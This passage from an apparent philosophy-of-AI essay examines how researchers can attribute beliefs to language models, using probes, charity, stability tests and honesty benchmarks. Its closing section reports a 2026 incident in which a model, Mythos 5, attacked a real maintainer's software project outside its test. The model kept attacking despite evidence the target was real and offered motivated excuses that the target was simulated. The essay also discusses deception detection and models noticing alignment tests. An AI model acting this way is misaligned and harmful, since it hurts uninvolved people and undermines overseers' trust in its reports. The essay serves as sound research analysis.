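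An experiment on retraction has the same limit. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tended to retract answers that a belief probe marked as incorrect and to stand by those it marked as correct, even where the probe's reading disagreed with the facts. Steering along the belief direction changed whether they retracted. This is good evidence that models use the representation, and it is encouraging that the representation guides behaviour even when it is wrong, as a false belief would. But the speaker who retracts or stands by an answer is normally the Assistant, so the belief could be the Assistant's rather than the model's.

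### Whose evidence counts?

Charity can't exclude the well-informed rivals, because they agree with the model about nearly everything. A simulated Aristotle should be easier to exclude. A direction that marks "The Sun orbits the Earth" as true is inaccurate, and Herrmann and Levinstein could reject it as the model's belief for that reason alone. Lewis's interpreter can't reject it so quickly, because reasonable people with poor evidence make mistakes.

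Suppose Aristotle and the network both start with even odds on whether the Earth stands still. If Aristotle judges that what he can see and feel is 20 times more likely on a stationary Earth, he should give a stationary Earth a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. The network's training data describes the same observations, but also contains reports from telescopes and spacecraft. If those reports are a million times more likely on a moving Earth, the odds become 20 to 1,000,000, and the probability of a stationary Earth falls to about 0.002%. Both calculations use the same method and differ only in the evidence.

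| | As the network's belief | As Aristotle's belief |
|---|---|---|
| A direction that marks geocentrism as true | Unreasonable, given the training data | Reasonable, given what he could see |
| A direction that marks geocentrism as false | Reasonable, given the training data | Unreasonable, given what he could see |

Charity therefore matches each direction with a believer, but an interpreter can't use it to tell which believer is there. To work out what a subject ought to believe, the interpreter must know whose evidence to consider. Lewis never had this difficulty with Karl, because Karl is one man with one life history.

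Models seem to apply something like Lewis's charity to the characters they write about. Steele and colleagues used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. In another test, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone repainting it. GPT-4o mini gave the new colour as the character's belief 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and the old colour 84% of the time when the character did not. If a model gives its characters the beliefs that their evidence supports, those beliefs will look reasonable to any interpreter who takes the character as the subject.

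The best reply is that we do know whom we are interpreting. The researcher is interpreting a network, just as Lewis's interpreter is interpreting Karl. Developers gave the training data to the network, not to Aristotle, so the beliefs we attribute should fit the network's evidence. Aristotle's opinions are then part of what the network knows about ancient astronomy. This interpretation also accounts for more of the network's behaviour, because someone with modern beliefs who can play Aristotle could produce all of its conversations, while a sincere geocentrist could produce only a few.

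The reply works well against Aristotle, provided that the network is the kind of thing that has beliefs. Anyone who thinks the believer is a conversation or a character will say that the reply assumes the point in dispute. Applying charity to whole accounts of who believes what doesn't settle the matter. On one account, a single network accepts modern astronomy and knows what Aristotle thought. On another, two characters each believe what their own evidence supports. Everybody is reasonable on both accounts, so charity gives no reason to prefer either. The account with one believer is simpler, but choosing it for that reason relies on simplicity rather than charity.

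Even if we grant that the network is the subject, the reply doesn't rule out the well-informed rivals. A simulated present-day astronomer relies on much the same evidence about the Sun as the network does, and so do the people whose views make up informed opinion. A belief that is reasonable on the network's evidence will normally be reasonable on theirs.

### Simplicity

Paul Christiano suggested a way to deal with such rivals in a reply to Burns's plan for finding a model's beliefs. If a linear probe can read the truth, reporting the truth takes much less computation than working out what would look true to people. A search for the simplest accurate probe should therefore find one that reports the truth before one that reports what would look true. Christiano thought that models would probably keep such a simple representation of truth for some time after passing human level, and Burns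 gave a similar hypothesis a probability of 75 to 80%. But Christiano was less sure why a model would represent facts that no human understands in a form that is easy to read as answers to ordinary-language questions.

The argument is strong against a probe that has to compute the human answer itself, but much weaker if the model has already computed it, because the human answer may then be just as easy to read. Models evidently do some of this computation for individual speakers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could read a character's belief from many attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video and text as input. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise used a single direction to separate the errors a persona shares from those it rejects.

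All directions at one layer have the same number of entries, so we need another measure of simplicity. A common choice is to penalise a probe by the squared length of its direction. Suppose one feature puts true and false statements at +2 and −2. A weight of 0.5 then gives scores of +1 and −1, with a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25. If a rival feature puts them at +1 and −1, the same scores need a weight of 1, with a penalty of 1. The penalty favours the more spread-out feature, which need not be anybody's belief. In Farquhar's experiment, for example, the feature for the random words was very spread out but was nobody's belief.

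Still, simplicity may help narrow the choice in particular models. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues could read what was true in a story from many more attention heads than a character's view of it. That suggests a preference for the facts of the story over the character's opinion, but it doesn't distinguish the facts from the opinion of someone who knows them.

### Stability

A belief should also survive a change of role. There is a precise version of this idea in the standard theory of how probabilities should respond to evidence. After a thinker learns E, the new probability of a claim H should be

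P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A user is just as likely to tell a model to play Darwin whether or not there is an aether, so that prompt shouldn't change the probability that there is one. If a probe's reading for "There is an aether" changes when the model is merely told to play a part, we have reason to doubt that the reading is a belief about the aether. A change after a long argument for the aether may not be suspect, because the argument might contain evidence.

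Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but don't make it a fifth criterion. They note that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one moment. But they think it may be reasonable to ask for some stability within a single conversation, where new information shouldn't generally cause a model to drop its beliefs.

A stability requirement would exclude a direction that follows whichever speaker is active, but not a fixed record of one speaker's opinions. In the quirky models, for example, Bob's errors probably remained readable while Alice was speaking. Informed common opinion might be the most stable of all, since what astronomers agree on doesn't depend on who is talking.

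### Does one view depend on the other?

A better way to separate a speaker's view from the model's own may be to check which one depends on the other. To work out what Noor the barista thinks is in her pitcher, a model has to track both what happened to the milk and what she saw, but it can track the milk without knowing her opinion. If models generally work this way, the beliefs they attribute to speakers depend on their knowledge of the world, and not the reverse. The model's own view would then be the one the others depend on.

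A researcher could test this by changing each representation in turn and asking about both Noor and the milk:

| | Change what the model represents as true | Change what it represents Noor as thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One-way dependence | Answers about Noor can change too | Answers about the milk stay the same |
| Two separate records | Answers about Noor stay the same | Answers about the milk stay the same |
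| One shared record | Answers about Noor change too | Answers about the milk change too |

Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one in the first column. When they asked Mistral-7B what characters with false beliefs thought, it answered correctly 33% of the time. Steering along the direction for the character's belief made almost no difference (30%). Steering against the direction for what was true in the story raised accuracy to 49%, and steering along a direction that separated the two views raised it to 66%. So changing the model's record of the facts affected its answers about the character.

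This is only weak evidence of dependence. Each question offered two answers, one fitting the facts and the other fitting the character's belief, so weakening the first would favour the second even if the two records were separate. The effect was also absent in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where steering against the facts barely changed accuracy (47% before and 46% after). Since all the questions were about characters, the experiment has no bearing on the second column.

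In the painting stories, Steele and colleagues found that a model works out Carol's belief from the events and from what she saw. But when the text states a character's belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw leaves the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases. The model can read a stated belief straight from the text without using the cup's real colour, so the dependence applies at best to beliefs the model has to infer.

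Their results on how models select between belief and reality are closer to the second row of the table. Removing the selector that matched a question ruined the answer, while removing the other one had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief selector had 16% of the normal effect when it replaced the reality selector, while the reality selector had 1% when it replaced the belief selector. Steele and colleagues think this slight asymmetry may reflect a tendency to treat reality as the default. However, the asymmetry was absent in Mistral and OLMo-2, and a selector is different from the knowledge it selects.

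The order of processing fits one-way dependence better. According to Steele and colleagues, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that representations of what is true in a story form in the earliest layers, and representations of a character's belief form in the middle layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the representation of the character's belief could depend on the earlier representation of the facts, but not the reverse. This order makes the dependence possible but does not show that it exists.

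One result hints at influence in the other direction. The model that learned of Qwen3's supposed mistake about the Great Wall repeated the mistake just as often when told that it was Claude. Learning about one speaker's error may therefore have affected what the model said as another, unless it already shared the misconception.

None of these experiments includes both changes and questions about both the speaker and the facts. An experiment that did would be worth running, because a clear one-way result would be a good reason to treat Noor's belief as something the model knows about her rather than as a belief of its own.

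Common opinion may be different, because the model's own beliefs could depend on it. A language model has never seen the Sun, and it learned its astronomy from what people wrote. If it still works out what is true from what informed people say, then informed opinion is the more basic representation, and a researcher who looks for the most basic one will find opinion instead of belief. But the model may no longer rely on that opinion, just as someone who learned from a textbook that the Earth moves can forget the textbook and keep the belief. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of what astronomers agree on and see whether its own view of the Sun also changes.

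## Can behaviour settle what the activations leave open?

All the tests of belief discussed so far start with something inside the model and check whether it behaves like a belief. An interpreter could instead start with what the model does and look inside only to explain it. Philosophers disagree about which order is better.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems by looking inside them for attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, for example that it will rain today. Believing this, wanting it and giving it a probability of 0.25 are three different attitudes to it. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the important attitudes a system has.

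Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to determine what it believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the network could represent it as a belief or as a goal. A system for assessing loans might represent that banks often refuse people from a certain group because it believes this or because it has this as a goal, and its developers would need to respond very differently in each case.

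Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active now from those that could become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the inactive ones in the weights. A probe reads only activations, so it may miss a belief that the network has in its weights.

The programme follows Lewis, who gave Karl's interpreter all the physical facts, rather than Davidson, whose interpreter had only behaviour. Researchers can read every number in a network, so they are closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter than anyone studying a person has ever been. But they must also decide whether a log entry belongs to the network, the conversation or the character.

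### Belief or working assumption?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs. Researchers usually list the features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, then look for a representation that has them. One problem is that the results depend on the concepts researchers bring. Probes of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede worry that the same could happen with truth and expert opinion.

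Their main objection uses a distinction by the philosopher Michael Bratman between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. An engineer may design a bridge on the assumption that traffic will double, though she doubts that it will. She reasons coherently from this assumption and uses it in hundreds of decisions, so it would do well on coherence and use. To find out whether she believes it, one has to change her situation:

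| | New evidence, same stakes | Same evidence, new stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Should change | Should stay the same |
| Acceptance | May stay the same | Can change |

If she drops the assumption when designing a cheap temporary bridge over the same river, she had only accepted it. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe can detect such a fine distinction, and think even designing the right dataset would be a research project. They would begin by recording what a model does as they vary the context, the evidence and the stakes, and would use internal tools as part of that work. They compare this to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and others argued in 2017 that understanding the brain requires careful study of behaviour.

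A defender of probes can reply that researchers could take probe readings in every cell of this table. The studies of historical personas and long conversations already did something similar by changing the context and checking whether the reading changed. The objection is therefore strong against a probe tested in one setting but much weaker against one tested in many. Friedman and Duede could accept this, because they want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests.

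The other reply is that behaviour can mislead in ways that internals might reveal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. Friedman and Duede, discussing desires, answer that even perfect access to the internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient. That seems right about sufficiency, since a full list of activations doesn't identify which of them are beliefs.

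### One statement, several explanations

Suppose a model says that the luminiferous aether exists. At least four explanations fit:

| What the model believes about the aether | What it is doing |
|---|---|
| It exists | Answering honestly |
| It doesn't exist | Playing a Victorian scientist |
| It doesn't exist | Trying to mislead the user |
| Nothing either way | Repeating a reply that training has fixed |

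The same trade-off between belief and desire made Karl's vote ambiguous. Smith and colleagues describe it as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. If a hungry dog ignores a covered dish, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, so we have to infer both from its actions. Saying that the model wants to predict text well doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to say that the dog wants to maximise its genetic fitness.

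Chatbots are especially hard to interpret because talking is all they do. If a man says the ice on a lake is safe but walks around it, his route is good evidence of what he believes. If a chatbot says the ice is safe and later says it isn't, we have only two statements and no special reason to treat either as its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code, since their actions can contradict what they say.

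### Would simplicity help?

An interpreter might hope to choose the simplest explanation of everything a system does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this wouldn't identify an agent's goals. They allow the interpreter to know the agent's whole policy π, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. An interpretation has two parts. The reward function R gives the agent's goals, and the planner p is everything that turns goals into actions, including any biases. The interpretation fits if

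p(R) = π

For any policy, at least three odd interpretations fit perfectly:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its only goal is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly irrational. It has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst option by its own standards.
- The agent has no goals, and the planner produces the same actions whatever R is.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject these interpretations, even though they look like cheating. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an interpretation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a sensible interpretation needs 1,000 bits for the planner and 200 bits for the goals. Running the planner on the goals reproduces the agent's behaviour, so a program of about 1,200 bits can produce that behaviour. The third interpretation consists of that program and a note that the agent wants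 nothing, so it is at most slightly longer than the sensible one. The other two need only a few more bits to turn the program into a reward function.

This raises a difficulty for Dennett's idea that beliefs and desires are real if they allow a shorter description of behaviour. If mentioning goals shortens the description, a rival description can be just as short by using the same program and calling the result a habit.

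The result carries over to beliefs, since an agent's beliefs about the world are part of its planner. The first interpretation shows this most clearly. If an agent values each act a for its own sake, at V(a), the expected utility of the act is

Σ P(w | a) × V(a) = V(a)

because the probabilities of all the possible worlds w add up to 1. The probabilities drop out, so the agent would act the same way whatever it believed. A model that simply likes to output "The aether exists" when its prompt mentions Darwin could have any opinion about the aether, or none.

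But the theorem is only about behaviour and simplicity, and Lewis's interpreter has more to work with. The principle of charity rules out interpreting a man as desiring only to do whatever he does, and it requires the interpreter to give him beliefs that fit his evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that an interpreter needs assumptions about what is reasonable that cannot come from observing behaviour. Examining a network's activations could also count against the third interpretation, if it showed that the network compares the likely results of its options before choosing one. But the interpreter would still need some reason to call one part of that computation a belief and another part a goal.

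### Labels for a lie detector

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest statements. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so they must know those beliefs to label the examples. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't yet have such examples for the deception that matters most, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

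Some apparent deception is closer to a reflex. A dog may whine at the door, then run out and play. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by checking whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

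Role-play causes more trouble, because models easily take a description of a situation as a cue to act it out. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention with a calm face before it assured the President that they were. This counts as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues think it looks like fiction, and an author isn't lying when they write a character who lies.

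They asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. All but one found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who had written a MASK prompt, it often answered that they were an AI safety researcher. (The questions may have made the model notice that the scene was artificial, so we can't be sure that it had already done so when it answered the President.)

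A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, so they doubt that it was only obeying instructions and conclude that the plain prompt changes its belief about what it is. A model firmly committed to playing a role would behave the same way. But if they are right, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a researcher would be wrong to label it a lie because Gemini gives a different answer in other conversations.

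Such errors can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test has 100 honest statements and 100 supposed lies, 30 of which are false statements that the prompt has led the model to believe. A perfect lie detector flags only the 70 real lies and scores 170 out of 200, or 85%. A detector that checks statements against the facts flags all 100 supposed lies and scores 100%.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could try to detect any statement a model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could instead use only cases where a model writes out its plan to deceive before answering. Labels based on these written plans are fairly reliable, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the plans' wording, and any deception the model doesn't write about would count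 as honest.

Researchers could also implant a known belief by further training. They would then have to check that the model had acquired it, using tests of belief depth that face the same doubts about role-play and context. Checking is even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief. Agents in real use provide more actions to learn from, but their actions usually have more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple lies may still work on strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently show that it does.

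### A target that the model called real

A case from 2026 shows that a model's beliefs can remain ambiguous even when it acts. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". AISI's first technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real.

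Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the task in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). During long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work, so they inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

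With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Here are six attributions of belief that fit these results at least roughly:

| Attribution | Belief while working | Belief when asked |
|---|---|---|
| It knows and carries on regardless | The maintainer is real | The maintainer is real |
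| It is mistaken, and gives the answer that the question seems to call for | The maintainer is simulated | The maintainer is simulated |
| Its belief depends on the situation | The maintainer is simulated | The maintainer is real |
| It forms a belief only when asked | None | The maintainer is real |
| It accepts for the sake of the task that the maintainer is simulated | The maintainer is real | The maintainer is real |
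| It treats the whole situation, including the question, as an exercise | Everything is simulated | Everything is simulated |

The model had evidently processed the summary, because when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. But it could follow that instruction without having any view about the maintainer, so the result doesn't support one row over another.

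The second row does not easily explain why the answers became more accurate as the evidence grew, though the answers may partly reflect how the researchers worded the question. When asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models compared showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three did, including Mythos 5.

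Some evidence supports the fourth row. Mythos 5 often attacked without writing anything about possible harm. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified this purpose in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards. So a question can produce a judgement that doesn't appear in the model's earlier reasoning. Chalmers could say that the belief was already there but inactive, though that can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the model considered the harm and then attacked.

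Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 frequently argued that a profile mentioning AI coding tools must be bait, though many real programmers use such tools. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed that the environment was artificial, though the year really was 2026. The longer it worked on the task, the more often it called the maintainer simulated.

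This fits the third row well, since people who reason this way often end up sincerely believing what suits them. But people also make excuses they don't believe, which would fit the first or fifth row. To separate those two, a researcher could raise the stakes without changing the evidence and see whether the model stops assuming the maintainer is simulated.

The sixth row is hard to exclude because the maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that held this belief was correct, although the same belief had been wrong in July. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main comparison for this reason, but they don't think the problem undermines their findings about Mythos 5.

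Attributing a mistaken belief to the model is easier to defend in similar incidents at Anthropic. The prompt falsely described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted in the post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*. A reasonable person given that description might well have taken a real company for part of the exercise, so Lewis's version of charity supports attributing that belief to Claude. It gives much less support for attributing the same belief to Mythos 5 after 16 pieces of evidence to the contrary.

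Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they admit are hard to verify because both come from the models under investigation. A truth probe could provide different evidence. If it gave the same reading for "The maintainer is a real person" while Mythos 5 was working and when it was answering questions, that would count against the third row. If the reading changed, that would count against the first. But before trusting the probe in a long task, researchers would have to test it on similar tasks in which they already knew what the model believed about its target.
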